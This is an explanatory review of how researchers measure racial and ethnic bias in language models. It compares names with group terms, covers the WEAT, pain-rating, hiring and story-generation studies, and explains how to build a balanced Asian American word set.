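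Markedness also affects tests that don't seem to be about race. May and colleagues note that the stereotype of the angry Black woman contradicts common ideas about "women", which suggests that people often picture White women when they use the word. We may therefore learn little about Asian American women from a gender test that uses "woman" and "she", even though both words include them by definition.

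### Building an Asian American set

The following set is an illustration, not a published or tested dataset. It applies the checks above to a group that C3 leaves out, with European Americans as the comparison.

The first step is to decide whom the set should represent. The federal category "Asian" covers people with origins in East, Southeast, South and Central Asia. Three terms from each of the first three regions make nine, one more than the minimum: Chinese, Japanese and Korean; Cambodian, Filipino and Vietnamese; and Bangladeshi, Indian and Pakistani, each followed by "American". "Asian American" is better tested separately, because it overlaps with all nine and many Americans associate it mainly with East Asians. The set omits Central Asians, so the results should not be described as covering the whole category.

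Each term then needs a check for other meanings. "Indian American" contains the same two words as "American Indian", which refers to Native Americans. Averaging the GloVe vectors of the words gives both phrases the same vector, because an average ignores word order. Newer models take order into account, but their training text may still contain some confusion between the two. Dropping the term would leave out one of the largest Asian American groups, so it is better to run the test both with and without it.

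Grammar is easier to match, because all nine terms fit a sentence such as "My neighbor is a Korean American", whereas "My neighbor is a Chinese" would sound wrong. The European terms should have the same form, and either all the terms should have a hyphen or none should, because a hyphen can change how a model splits a phrase into tokens.

Length and frequency determine which European terms to choose. Every term has two words, but a model may split "Bangladeshi" into several pieces and keep "Irish" whole, so the researcher should count the pieces in the model being tested. Frequency matters because the WEAT can give misleading results when one side's words are much more common than the other's, according to earlier research that Antoniak and Mimno cite. The well-known European groups, such as Irish and Italian Americans, would be a poor match for Bangladeshi Americans. The frequencies below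 are invented, and a researcher would replace them with counts from a large collection of text:

| Asian American term | Uses per billion words | European American term | Uses per billion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese American | 900 | Italian American | 1,000 |
| Chinese American | 800 | Irish American | 900 |
| Korean American | 500 | German American | 450 |
| Indian American | 400 | Greek American | 350 |
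| Filipino American | 300 | Polish American | 250 |
| Vietnamese American | 250 | Portuguese American | 200 |
| Pakistani American | 60 | Ukrainian American | 70 |
| Cambodian American | 50 | Lithuanian American | 40 |
| Bangladeshi American | 15 | Albanian American | 20 |

With these numbers, the two sides have almost the same total, 3,275 and 3,280, and no term is more than about a third more common than its partner. The WEAT compares averages, so it doesn't need pairs, but pairing is a simple way to avoid putting most of the rare terms on one side. If the real counts were less even, the researcher would replace European terms until the counts matched.

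The match is still imperfect. Most of the European groups have been in the United States longer than most of the Asian ones, though some, such as Ukrainians and Albanians, include many recent immigrants. Pakistani and Bangladeshi Americans are mostly Muslim, and only the Albanian term partly matches this. Every term also counts equally, so Cambodian Americans affect the average as much as the far more numerous Chinese Americans. Equal weighting is useful for checking whether a model treats a range of Asian groups fairly, but an estimate for the average Asian American would need weights based on population.

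To make this a counterpart set, the names have to cover the same groups as the terms. The pain test of Young and Matthews has only Chinese and Japanese names on its Asian side, so these nine terms would not match it. A better match would be a list of 36 full names, four from each origin. The name counts that Lin and colleagues collected cover six of the nine origins, but names for Bangladeshi, Cambodian and Pakistani Americans would have to come from elsewhere. Dropping those three terms would leave only six, below the minimum. The European names would also need surnames such as Papadopoulos or Kowalski, because a first name such as Emily or Adam, as in C3, doesn't suggest Greek or Polish ancestry.

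Before relying on a result, the researcher should test how much it depends on particular words. Antoniak and Mimno recommend comparing several sets of words for the same group, because different sets can lead to different conclusions. With nine terms per side, a simple check is to repeat the test nine times, leaving out a different pair each time. If the effect disappears when "Pakistani American" and "Ukrainian American" are left out, the result probably has more to do with those two terms than with Asian Americans in general.

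## Do names and group terms give the same result?

Names and group terms often give different results for race. In an older experiment on word vectors, names produced clear gaps between Black and White Americans, while group terms produced almost none. In most of the recent chatbot tests, however, answers change more when a prompt states someone's race than when it gives only a name.

### The same race test with names and with terms

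Husse and Spitz ran the race test, C3, on five models, once with its 64 names and once with 30 group terms such as "Irish American" and "Nigerian American". These are the effect sizes for three scoring methods, where a positive value means that the European American words lie closer to the pleasant words.

| Model | Whole sentence: names | Whole sentence: terms | Single word: names | Single word: terms | Reddit comments: names | Reddit comments: terms |
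|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.37 | −0.03 | 0.58 | −0.11 | 0.46 | −0.06 |
| BERT | 0.68 | −0.09 | 0.81 | −0.45 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 1.24 | 0.43 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| OPT | −0.18 | −0.02 | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.02 |
| BLOOM | −0.29 | −0.15 | 0.25 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

They used the fourth method, based on word probabilities, only with BERT. It gave 0.43 for names and 0.35 for terms, one of the closest matches in the experiment.

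Across all 16 comparisons, the score was positive 12 times with names and three times with terms. But 13 of the term scores were between −0.15 and 0.15, so they usually indicated little preference for either group, not an opposite preference. The main exception is BERT's single-word score, from which a researcher would have concluded that BERT favors European Americans if they had used only names, or African Americans if they had used only terms.

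Names and group terms gave more similar results for gender than for race, though mainly in the direction of the bias. On ELMo, BERT and OPT, the direction matched in all ten comparisons for each of the two gender tests, but in only three of ten for the race test. The sizes were close in the occupation test, where ELMo's single-word scores were 1.21 with names and 1.08 with terms, but not in the career-and-family test (C6), where they were 1.41 and 0.46. This may be because the C6 terms include "brother", "son", "sister" and "daughter", which are family words themselves and could pull both the male and female sets toward the family side.

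The largest reversals came from the tests comparing European American men with African American women. In one, BERT's word-probability score was 0.36 with names and −0.76 with group terms.

Husse and Spitz conclude that group terms are preferable for measuring gender bias, because they work about as well as names and add less bias of other kinds. For race, they consider names most suitable, but group terms better than those in their trial set might perform differently.

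The five models are now out of date, and none is a chatbot. ELMo dates from 2018 and BLOOM from 2022, and Husse and Spitz used the smallest versions of OPT and BLOOM. The comparison is still useful as evidence about the tests, but it can't show how a current model treats people.

### Why the scores differ

The most likely explanation is that the names come mainly from long-established Black families, while the African terms mostly describe recent immigrants.

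The choice of group terms also made a large difference to BERT's word-probability scores. When Husse and Spitz used only the words "white" and "black", the effect size was 0.93, compared with 0.35 for the longer list of terms and 0.43 for the names. The results for the two sets of group terms therefore differed much more than the results for the longer list and the names.

The rarity of these terms could explain why many of their scores are close to zero. The models may have few associations of any kind with Eritrean Americans or Bosnian Americans, as with the Muhamasheen of Yemen.

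How researchers combine the pieces of a split word made only a moderate difference for the names in C3. GPT-2's single-word score for these names was 1.24 with the average of the pieces, 1.03 with the first piece and 0.76 with the last, all higher than the 0.43 for terms. Husse and Spitz don't give this breakdown for the race terms.

Names also carry information about age, class and gender, which could widen the gap between two lists of names. When Bhetwal and colleagues had models choose between names, gender had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race.

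The five models in this experiment weren't trained to follow instructions or avoid offensive answers, so such training can't explain these results. It is a common explanation for results from chatbots, which companies do train this way and which may therefore respond more carefully when a prompt mentions race.

### Does a significant result mean a better test?

Husse and Spitz found larger significant effects with names than with group terms, especially on ELMo and GPT-2. This doesn't show that names detect racial bias better, because a significant result only shows that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between two lists, not that ethnicity caused it.

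A test comparing White names popular with wealthy families to White names popular with poor families might find a large, highly significant gap, although both sets of names represent the same ethnic group. If the Black and White names in a race test also differ in class, some of the gap could come from class. Names would then produce more significant results than group terms partly because they measure class as well as race.

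A score near zero also doesn't prove that group terms are a cleaner measure than names. Group terms may avoid the social class signal in names but still miss a real bias, because the model has learned little about the terms or because they describe the wrong people. Counting significant results therefore can't show which set is better.

A better check is whether the score predicts what a model does in practice, such as which applicant it recommends. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2022), a comparison of bias measures for language models, found no tangible evidence that bias in a model's internal associations was related to bias in its practical uses. Many of the measures also gave conflicting results and depended heavily on the chosen words and sentences. The paper recommends testing models on practical tasks instead of using measures based on word vectors.

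Husse and Spitz also found that the choice of sentences affects the score. When they replaced the template sentences with Reddit comments, BERT's single-word score for names fell from 0.81 to 0.22. That drop is about as large as many of the differences between names and group terms.

### The pain test with names and labels

Young and Matthews used a practical task, their pain test, to find out whether names would reveal a bias that explicit labels hide. One version of a case began with a line such as "a 38-year-old Black woman", and the other gave only a name and an age. They compared each group's results with those for White men on the same case.

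In a pilot, the cases also included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10. Two of the four models copied that number every time, and the other two copied it in 61 and 83 percent of answers. A model that copies the number isn't judging the patient, so Young and Matthews replaced the ratings with descriptions of behavior, such as pacing or grimacing.

The first study used six cases and four fairly small models. Neither names nor labels produced a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The largest difference in pain ratings was 0.12 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The results for opioids were less precise and could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

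The second study covered 17 models in 24 configurations, each a model with particular settings, and added the 50 Q-Pain cases for most of them. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons, and none was statistically significant after correcting for all the comparisons in the study. Six were significant under a weaker correction that counted only the comparisons within a single configuration. All six came from explicit labels and favored Black patients over White men. Four were differences of 0.15 to 0.17 points in pain ratings. The other two came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which offered opioids to Black men and Black women about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

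For one of the six differences, labels and names had almost the same effect. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek rated Black men's pain 0.147 points higher than White men's when the prompt used labels and 0.140 points higher when it used names. Only the label difference remained statistically significant after correction, so it would be too strong to conclude that labels affect the models and names don't.

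Over all 17 configurations that ran the Q-Pain cases, the labels had only a slightly stronger effect:

| | Labels | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations that rated Black patients' pain higher than White patients' | 15 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| Median difference in pain rating | 0.03 points | 0.02 points |
| Largest difference in pain rating | 0.15 points | 0.08 points |

Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a possible sign of the hidden bias that Young and Matthews were looking for. When only names signaled race, it offered opioids to Black women 6.7 percentage points less often than to White men. With labels, no group differed from White men by more than 1.3 points. But the 6.7-point difference was not statistically significant after correction, so it could be due to chance.

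In the first study, the model gemma3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but most of the difference came from one name. Greg Baker, one of the two White men's names, had the lowest average rating of all 16 names. The other groups scored on average 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh, the other White man's name. If Greg Baker had been the only White man's name in the test, the difference would have looked like an effect of race.

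These results apply to short prompts and short answers. The medical case also determined most of each rating, so the patient's identity could have only a small effect. In the first study, one model, llama3.2, gave the same rating to every patient with a given case, whatever their name or race.

### Names and labels in everyday advice

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested names and group terms on requests for medical, salary and legal advice. A note before each request gave either the user's first name, such as Tyrone, or a description, such as "a Black male". They also signaled race through dialect and earlier conversations. They sent a total of 14.8 million prompts to three models. The study covered only Black and White users.

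For each request, the study measured how much a cue, such as a name or group label, changed the model's answer compared with no cue, then correlated these changes across cues. A correlation of 1 means that two cues changed the answers in the same pattern, and 0 means that the patterns were unrelated. The average correlation between names and labels for the same group was 0.84, so their effects were similar, but the two were not interchangeable.

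Three lists of names, with few names in common, had an average correlation of 0.99. The correlation between Black and White names was also about 0.99, so the agreement between lists doesn't show that names measure race consistently. The models seem to have reacted mostly to having a name in the prompt, whatever race it suggested. The correlation between Black and White labels was lower, at 0.89, so the labels distinguished the groups somewhat better.

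The average gaps between Black and White users followed the same pattern. Names usually produced little or no gap, while labels and dialect often produced one. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two of the four cues gave gaps in clearly opposite directions. Dialect and earlier conversations disagreed most often with the majority of cues, and names rarely did, so this count doesn't mean that names and labels contradicted each other eight times.

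Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found an even larger contrast in seven models, this time including Asian and Hispanic users. For each of eight sets of questions, they checked whether answers differed by race, gender or age, which makes 24 combinations. They found significant differences in one combination when they used names and in 20 when they used explicit labels.

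That comparison exaggerates the effect of labels, because the cue's position also changed. The names were in the system prompt, the background instructions a model receives before a conversation, while the labels were in the user's own message. Weeber and colleagues think that models give more weight to the user's message because it comes later. They also suggest that when users mention their race, a model may respond as if they want an answer that takes it into account. The totals include gender and age, so they don't show how often labels changed the results for race alone.

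### Does the model connect the name with the group?

A name can only act as a signal of race if the model connects it with a group. Tonneau and colleagues checked this by asking the models to guess each user's race from the same prompts, with "Black", "White" and "Unknown" as the options. This is how often they answered "Black" for the Black users:

| Model | Explicit label | Names, across three lists |
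|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 percent | 4.7 to 11.2 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3 percent | 8.6 to 35.6 percent |
| OLMo 2 7B | 65.1 percent | About 0 percent |

With no cue, Llama and OLMo guessed "White" for nearly every user, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown". A name-based test of Llama or OLMo may therefore compare users with White names to users with Black names whom the model also classifies as White. A small gap would then be weak evidence of how the model treats people it identifies as Black.

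The model's guess about a user's race also predicted its answers better than the race the researchers had tried to signal. GPT-5.2's salary suggestions differed by about $1,240 between users it guessed were Black and users it guessed were White, after controlling for the request and the complexity of its wording. The intended race made no clear difference after also controlling for the guess.

But names could affect a model's answers even when the model fails to guess the race they are meant to signal. Dialect had this kind of effect on OLMo, which never guessed "Black" from dialect but changed its advice in response to it more than the other two models did. Asking for a guess is still a useful check on a list of names.

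### What the label "White" does to a test

Labels give a clearer signal than names, but they can distort the comparison in another way. Kohankhaki and colleagues put race words into ready-made sentences and had models classify each one as positive, neutral or negative. One sentence described a cartoonist as someone who draws cartoons or comics, which should be classified as neutral whether the cartoonist is White, Hispanic or Asian.

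They used three sets of sentences and six groups, including Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. For each group, they measured how often a model wrongly classified a positive or neutral sentence as negative, and subtracted the average for all groups. If a model made this mistake in 12 percent of sentences about White people and 8 percent on average, the gap for White people would be 4 percentage points. (These figures are invented.)

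In one set of sentences, most models wrongly classified sentences about White people as negative more often than average. In all three sets, many models also wrongly classified sentences about White people as positive less often than average. The gaps were often similar for sentences about African Americans, so a test with only these two group terms could have found little difference between them, even where both groups fared worse than the others.

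Kohankhaki and colleagues hypothesize that the errors come from markedness, meaning that the models handle the label "White" badly because it is unusual. They don't think the models are really biased against White people. They cite studies that identified people's groups without putting race words in the text and did not find this pattern. But they did not run a name-based test themselves, so their experiment can't show whether using names would remove the errors.

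The problem may be shrinking in newer models. The largest difference between groups in the rate of wrongly negative answers averaged 20.7 percentage points for Llama 2 13B and 2.0 points for Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 was also more accurate overall, at 82 percent compared with 65 percent, and making fewer mistakes limits how large the difference can be.

Markedness could also explain the results of the pain test, where the significant differences all came from labels and favored Black patients. Young and Matthews suggest, but did not test, that training may have taught the models to take particular care when a prompt states a patient's race. Kohankhaki and colleagues used models without such training, so a label can lower the results for White people without it. But in those models, results were often as bad with the Black label as with the White one, which doesn't match the pain results. The tasks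 are also too different for one study to show what caused the other's results.

Here too, a third version that doesn't mention race would help separate the explanations. If adding "Black" to "a 38-year-old man" raises the pain rating and adding "White" doesn't change it, trained caution is more plausible. If adding "White" lowers the rating and adding "Black" doesn't change it, markedness is more plausible. Researchers could also test the same model before and after its chatbot training, since only the later version could have learned the caution.

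## What do tests find when they include more groups?

Tests with more than two groups find that language models treat different minorities differently. In the largest one, compared with people with White names, models rated people with Asian names as more intelligent but less likely to be leaders, and people with Arab names as more hireable but less warm. Most of the differences are small, and hiring studies have reached different conclusions about which groups the models favor. Native American names appear in only a few of these tests, and Pacific Islander names in hardly any.

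### Nineteen models and 39 judgments

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organizations between January and March 2026. The newest were GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Text annotation means labeling texts for qualities such as tone or personality, which researchers increasingly have models do instead of people.

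Each model read short self-introductions, such as "Hi, I'm Mei. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." It then answered yes or no to one of 39 statements about the person, for instance that she is intelligent, lazy or a leader. The model also judged the same text with a White name of the same gender. The test used 40 names for each of five groups (Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and White), and the models gave about 4 million answers in all.

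The gap is the percentage of "yes" answers for a minority group's names minus the percentage for White names. If a model calls 54 of 100 people with Asian names intelligent, and 50 of 100 people with White names, the gap is 4 percentage points. These are some of the average gaps across the 19 models, in percentage points:

| Judgment | Arab | Asian | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +7.6 | +3.0 | +3.1 | −0.1 |
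| Intelligent | +3.8 | +4.3 | — | +3.6 |
| Leader | — | −3.2 | — | −2.3 |
| Dominant | −1.7 | −2.7 | +0.4 | −2.6 |
| Warm | −2.4 | −2.5 | −2.3 | — |
| Poor | +1.2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +2.2 |
| Self-disciplined | −2.6 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −2.8 |

(A dash means that no model had a statistically significant gap and Törnberg gives no average.)

The models also rated people with Asian names as less confident (−3.6) and less sociable (−4.0). Törnberg compares this profile to the "bamboo ceiling", a term for the barriers that keep Asian Americans out of leadership jobs even when others consider them highly capable.

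The models rated people with Arab names as more ambitious but worse at communicating. Eighteen of the 19 models also rated them as less angry than people with White names, the opposite of a common stereotype. The models rated people with Hispanic names as more analytical and assertive, but more often judged them to be poor and less often judged them to have a background in science or technology. The largest negative gap in the table was in self-discipline, for people with Black names. The models also rated them as slightly more aggressive and gossipy, but more nurturing and sociable.

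Some of these gaps are less specific to one group than the profiles suggest. Asian, Arab and Hispanic names all raised the intelligence rating by about 4 points, and all four minority groups got lower ratings for self-discipline. A test with only Asian and White names would have made the higher intelligence rating look like a stereotype about Asians. Since Hispanic names raised it nearly as much, part of the cause may be the White names used for comparison, such as Peggy, Willard and Jerry. The lower self-discipline rating for Asian names doesn't fit the stereotype of Asian Americans as hardworking.

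### How much weight can these gaps bear?

If the groups appeared equally often, a model judged about 750 pairs of texts per minority group for each statement. A gap of 4.3 points then means about 32 more "yes" answers for Asian names than for White names. With so few pairs, a gap of this size is hard to tell from chance in any single model.

Only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, judgment and group, about 4 percent, were statistically significant after Törnberg corrected for the number of tests. Without the correction, chance alone could produce that many. The correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, usually to 5 percent, which would be about six of the 116. Some of the gaps are therefore almost certainly real, but most models showed no clear gap on most judgments.

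The evidence for the group profiles comes mainly from agreement between models. For example, only three models had a significant gap for Asian names and confidence, but 18 of 19 had a gap in the same direction. That much agreement would happen by chance about once in 13,000 tries if the models were independent. They aren't, because eight of the 19 come from OpenAI, most models learn from similar web text, and all of them judged the same names in the same introductions.

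The choice of names also limits the results. Törnberg started with the voter-record dictionary, which has no Arab category, and used a language model to pick names from its "Other" column that were close to phrases such as "Arab person". Most of the chosen names fit, such as Fatima and Mahmoud, but the Arab list also includes Arlene, Shari, Alain and the Indian name Rajesh. A model probably treats Arlene much like a White name, so these errors are more likely to shrink the Arab gaps than to create them. The Asian names are all Chinese, Japanese or Korean, so the "bamboo ceiling" profile doesn't necessarily apply to Indian, Filipino or Vietnamese Americans.

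The introductions also give very little information about the person. Names may matter less when a text contains more relevant information, as in the pain test. In the first study by Young and Matthews, every model's average pain ratings for the four Asian names and the four Hispanic names were within 0.04 points of its average for the four White names, on a scale from 0 to 10.

A second experiment by Törnberg used dialect instead of names and found much larger gaps. The models read the same content in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. They called the writer hireable 30.5 percentage points less often when the text was in African American Vernacular English, whereas Black names had raised hireability by 3.1 points. Part of the difference may come from the models judging the writing style, and the hireability result is based on only 15 pairs of texts. The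 experiment included no dialects associated with Hispanic, Asian or Arab Americans, so it didn't test whether the same reversal would happen for them.

### Do models favor minority job applicants?

The strongest result in the names experiment is the higher hireability rating for Arab names. All 19 models rated them higher, and the gap was significant in 12. Researchers usually find the reverse when they send invented applications to human employers. Törnberg suggests that companies trained their models not to reject applicants with minority names and overcorrected. If so, the correction didn't apply to every minority, because Hispanic names had no advantage on average and only seven models favored them. The gap for Black names was positive in all 19 models but not significant in any of them.

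A person who enjoys quiet moments at home has not given anyone much reason to hire them, so résumé tests are better evidence about hiring. Their results conflict. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, summarize several:

- An and colleagues (2024) found that models favored White applicants over Hispanic ones when writing e-mails about hiring decisions. The acceptance rates also changed with the wording of the request, across 820 templates.
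- An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés. It gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones.
- Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models favored Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates once the prompts included realistic details about the job.

The second and third results can't both describe how models in general treat Black men. The tests used different models, tasks and prompts, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

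Keita and colleagues ran one of the broadest hiring tests so far. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made 12 versions of each, with a man's and a woman's version for White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American applicants. Five models estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment for every version. Although the study was published in November 2026, it tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, so we can learn little from it about the newest models.

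The clearest result was that the men's versions got higher average salary estimates in every ethnic group and on every model, by about 1 to 3 percent overall. Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent across models and are harder to interpret, because the versions differed in more than the name. A closing passage listed memberships that suited the group and, for the Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions, a language. A second language or a professional society might affect a salary estimate regardless of ethnicity, and that effect can't be separated from the effect of ethnicity in these résumés.

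Testing a résumé with and without a name can show whether a model reacts to ethnicity or just to the presence of a name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) did this with Black, Hispanic and White names. One Claude model rated two of the résumés higher with a name from any of the three groups than with no name. A Gemini model rated an underqualified applicant lower with a name from any of the groups. In both cases, comparing the groups only with each other could have found little difference, even though adding a name changed the score. One ChatGPT model raised its rating of an underqualified résumé only when it had a Black name.

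The format of the question can create a gap between groups that has nothing to do with ethnicity. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine models that anyone can download, using 620 versions of résumés and 41,717 pairwise comparisons. When the models had to choose one of two applicants, they seemed to select one group only 39 times for every 100 times they selected the other. The study attributes this gap to the format of the answers and the order of the applicants. Models often choose whichever option comes first or last, so researchers should at least show every pair in both orders and allow a tie.

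### When scores change without favoring a group

A model can also give the same résumé different scores under different names without consistently favoring anyone. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem in résumé summaries, which some employers now have models write before a recruiter or another model makes a decision. The study used 320 first names for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women and collected nearly a million summaries from GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma.

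Each summary had three factual sentences, followed by a fourth that assessed how well the applicant suited the job. The models almost never mentioned the applicant's name. On average, the summaries were nearly the same length and equally positive for every group. Differences appeared in a minority of cases, mostly in the fourth sentence. In one example, Llama wrote that an applicant with an Asian woman's name had "the ability to direct staff", but with a Black man's name it wrote of "staff management", which suggests the applicant had already managed staff.

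Nghiem and colleagues then had two models score each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. For every résumé, they compared the scores under eight names, one for each combination of race and gender. The table shows how often the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart, for summaries that Gemma wrote:

| What the scoring model read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
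| The résumé itself | 5.4 percent | 8.1 percent |
| The whole summary | 5.9 percent | 8.3 percent |
| Only the fourth sentence | 14.0 percent | 20.6 percent |

When the judges read the résumés themselves, some groups consistently scored higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence, the differences between group averages almost disappeared, but changing the name was more likely to change an applicant's score by two points or more. Comparing only the averages would have made the second method look fairer.

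Not all of this variation comes from ethnicity. Nghiem and colleagues also had each model write two summaries for the same name. Of the cases with a large change between names, 72 to 88 percent also had a large change between the two summaries for a single name, so the model's wording was already unstable for most of these résumés. Ethnicity still seems to play some part, because large changes were usually more common between names from different racial groups than between names from the same group. Hispanic and Asian names were often among the pairs with the most frequent large changes, which a study with only Black and White names could not have found.

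Some large new studies still cover only Black and White applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 6,006 real job advertisements and 24,024 pairs of applicants, but it took its names from the two best-known experiments with human employers, which compared only those two groups.

### Native American names

A model may not recognize Native Americans even when a test includes them. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify each applicant's group in a sample of 504 résumés. The models recognized the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5 percent of the time but the Native American versions only 48 percent of the time, even though the résumés included memberships as well as names. When the models didn't recognize a Native American version, they usually answered that the group was unclear. A small gap for Native Americans in this test could therefore mean that the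 models treated them fairly or that the models often didn't recognize the group.

The rate for White versions was only 8 percent, probably because of markedness. The most distinctive items on a White applicant's résumé were an alumni network and some volunteering. The comparison is therefore mostly between applicants with a visible minority identity and applicants with no visible identity.

Surnames can signal a group more clearly than first names. Wei, Carvalho and Stamper (2024), in *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game*, used census surnames for five groups, including Native Americans. About 94 percent of the 17,553 people named Begay are Native American, as are 95 percent of those named Yazzie. Both surnames pass all the usual probability thresholds, while very few Native American first names do. But Begay and Yazzie are Navajo names, and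 Locklear, another of the top three, is common among the Lumbee of North Carolina. A set built from such names therefore represents a few peoples much better than it represents Native Americans in general.

Wei and colleagues ranked surnames by how common they are within each group, which favors names that are distinctive and widespread. They then asked each model whether statements such as "Ms. Johnson is African American" were true, and kept the combinations of title and surname that the model linked most clearly to one group. In one odd result, Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, identified "Mr. Bean" as White but not "Ms. Bean", perhaps because of the television character.

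The test was based on the trust game, an experiment from economics. In this version, an investor has $10 and another player, the trustee, has $2. The game has three steps:

1. The investor gives some of the $10 to a banker.
2. The banker triples the money and passes it to the trustee.
3. The trustee may send some of it back to the investor.

An investor who trusts the other player will usually give more. The researchers described a game between, say, Ms. Lopez and Mr. Tsosie and had the model predict how much Ms. Lopez, the investor, would give. They calculated the prediction by averaging all the amounts from $0 to $10, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If a model assigns a 50 percent chance each to $4 and $6, its prediction is $5.

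The trustee's race had a statistically significant effect on the predictions of all five models: Phi-2, and the basic and chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The test checks whether the averages for the five groups are all equal, so one unusual group is enough to produce a significant result. The result therefore doesn't show that the models predicted smaller amounts for Native Americans. When the investor was a White man, Phi-2 predicted larger amounts for Hispanic women than for Hispanic men, and smaller amounts for White women than for White men. Its predictions for Native American men and women didn't clearly differ.

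The results also look more certain than they are. Each group of trustees had 17 names, and the researchers used each name in 16 games with different investors, for a total of 272 games per group. The statistical test treated every game as separate evidence, so one surname with an unusual association could count 16 times. Chat training had a much larger effect than any difference between names that Wei and colleagues describe. It raised Llama 2's average prediction from about $4 to more than $7 and lowered Mistral's from about $4 to less than $2.

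### Who appears in stories about Americans?

The tests described so far give the model a name and measure its response. Shieh and colleagues instead had five models from 2023 (ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2) write 500,000 short stories about Americans, and checked which names the models gave the characters. The stories were about school, work and personal relationships. Half the prompts described characters without a difference in power, such as a student who excels in science. The other half put one character in a stronger position, such as a star student who tutors a struggling one.

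In the stories without a power difference, between 71 and 84 percent of the characters were White, depending on the model and the subject, compared with about 59 percent of Americans. Middle Eastern characters were the most underrepresented. In stories about work, their share of the characters was only 22 percent of their share of the population.

The figure for Pacific Islanders in the same stories was higher, at 66 percent, but it is probably misleading. The count splits each character among all the groups, so even a character named John adds a tiny amount to the Pacific Islander total. The models hardly ever used a name with a Pacific Islander probability above 24 percent or a Native American probability above 10 percent. Most of the measured representation must therefore come from small fractions of common names, not from characters a reader would recognize as belonging to either group.

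Few first names are distinctively Native American in voter records, so these low probabilities alone don't prove that the models left both groups out. A model could have written about a Native American character named Joseph. But Shieh and colleagues also searched the stories for terms such as "Native American", "Samoa" and "Muscogee" and found few of them. Most Native and Pacific Islander nations never appeared.

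Characters from other minorities became much more common when the story needed someone to help. These are the counts for some names in the school stories:

| Name | Most likely group | No power difference | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | White | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | White | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | Hispanic | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | Hispanic | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
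| Jamal | Black | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Amari | Black | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |
| Priya | Asian | 0 | 52 | 21 |
| Hiroshi | Asian | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Ahmed | Middle Eastern | 0 | 0 | 134 |

Shieh and colleagues summarize the pattern with a subordination ratio, a group's share of the weaker roles divided by its share of the stronger ones. The ratio is about 37 for Maria, 184 for Juan and 0.54 for Sarah. In one story written by Claude 2.0, John tutors Maria, who has just moved from Mexico and is struggling in Spanish class, although Spanish is her native language.

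The highest ratio for any group was about 1,309, for Hispanic male students in Claude 2.0's stories. Ratios this high are unstable because the stronger role is rare. If Juan had been the star student 18 times instead of 12, his ratio would have fallen from 184 to 123. A single name can also distort a group's result. Amari was the star student 1,251 times, but all of those stories came from PaLM 2.

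The overall pattern holds beyond these extremes. Shieh and colleagues compared Asian, Black, Hispanic and Middle Eastern men and women across the five models and three subjects. In 104 of the 120 combinations of group, gender, model and subject, the characters appeared more often in the weaker role. For White characters, this happened in one of 30 combinations.

### Nationalities in the same stories

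The prompt may explain these results because it calls the stronger character "American". A model might then pick a foreign character for the other role as a contrast. Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues examined this explanation in an April 2026 follow-up, *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*.

They first searched the same 500,000 stories for characters with a stated connection to another country. In stories with a power difference, 8,919 of these characters had the weaker role and 145 had the stronger one, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. Italians made up 42 percent of the foreign nationalities in stronger roles, nearly always because they were teaching someone to cook. No African nationality appeared in a stronger role.

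Typical roles also differed by nationality. Of the characters from India, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine, 59 percent were new employees training under an American software developer. Of those from a group of eight countries including Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya and Nigeria, 58 percent were patients of an American doctor. Characters from France, Japan and Brazil had a wider range of roles and were often friends or romantic partners. A test with a single "Asian" or "Black" category would miss most of these distinctions, because it would combine Indian with Japanese characters and Nigerian characters with African Americans.

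In the second part of the study, Nguyen and colleagues replaced "American" with each of 195 countries in turn, as in "a star student from Iran". They used a newer model, GPT-4.1 Nano, which wrote 292,500 stories. Only 172 stories had a character from a different country than the one in the prompt, and that character was always in the weaker role. This held whatever country the prompt named, which suggests that the wording of the prompt has an effect. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because the United States accounted for 21 of the 172 stories, while the next highest country, the Netherlands, had six.

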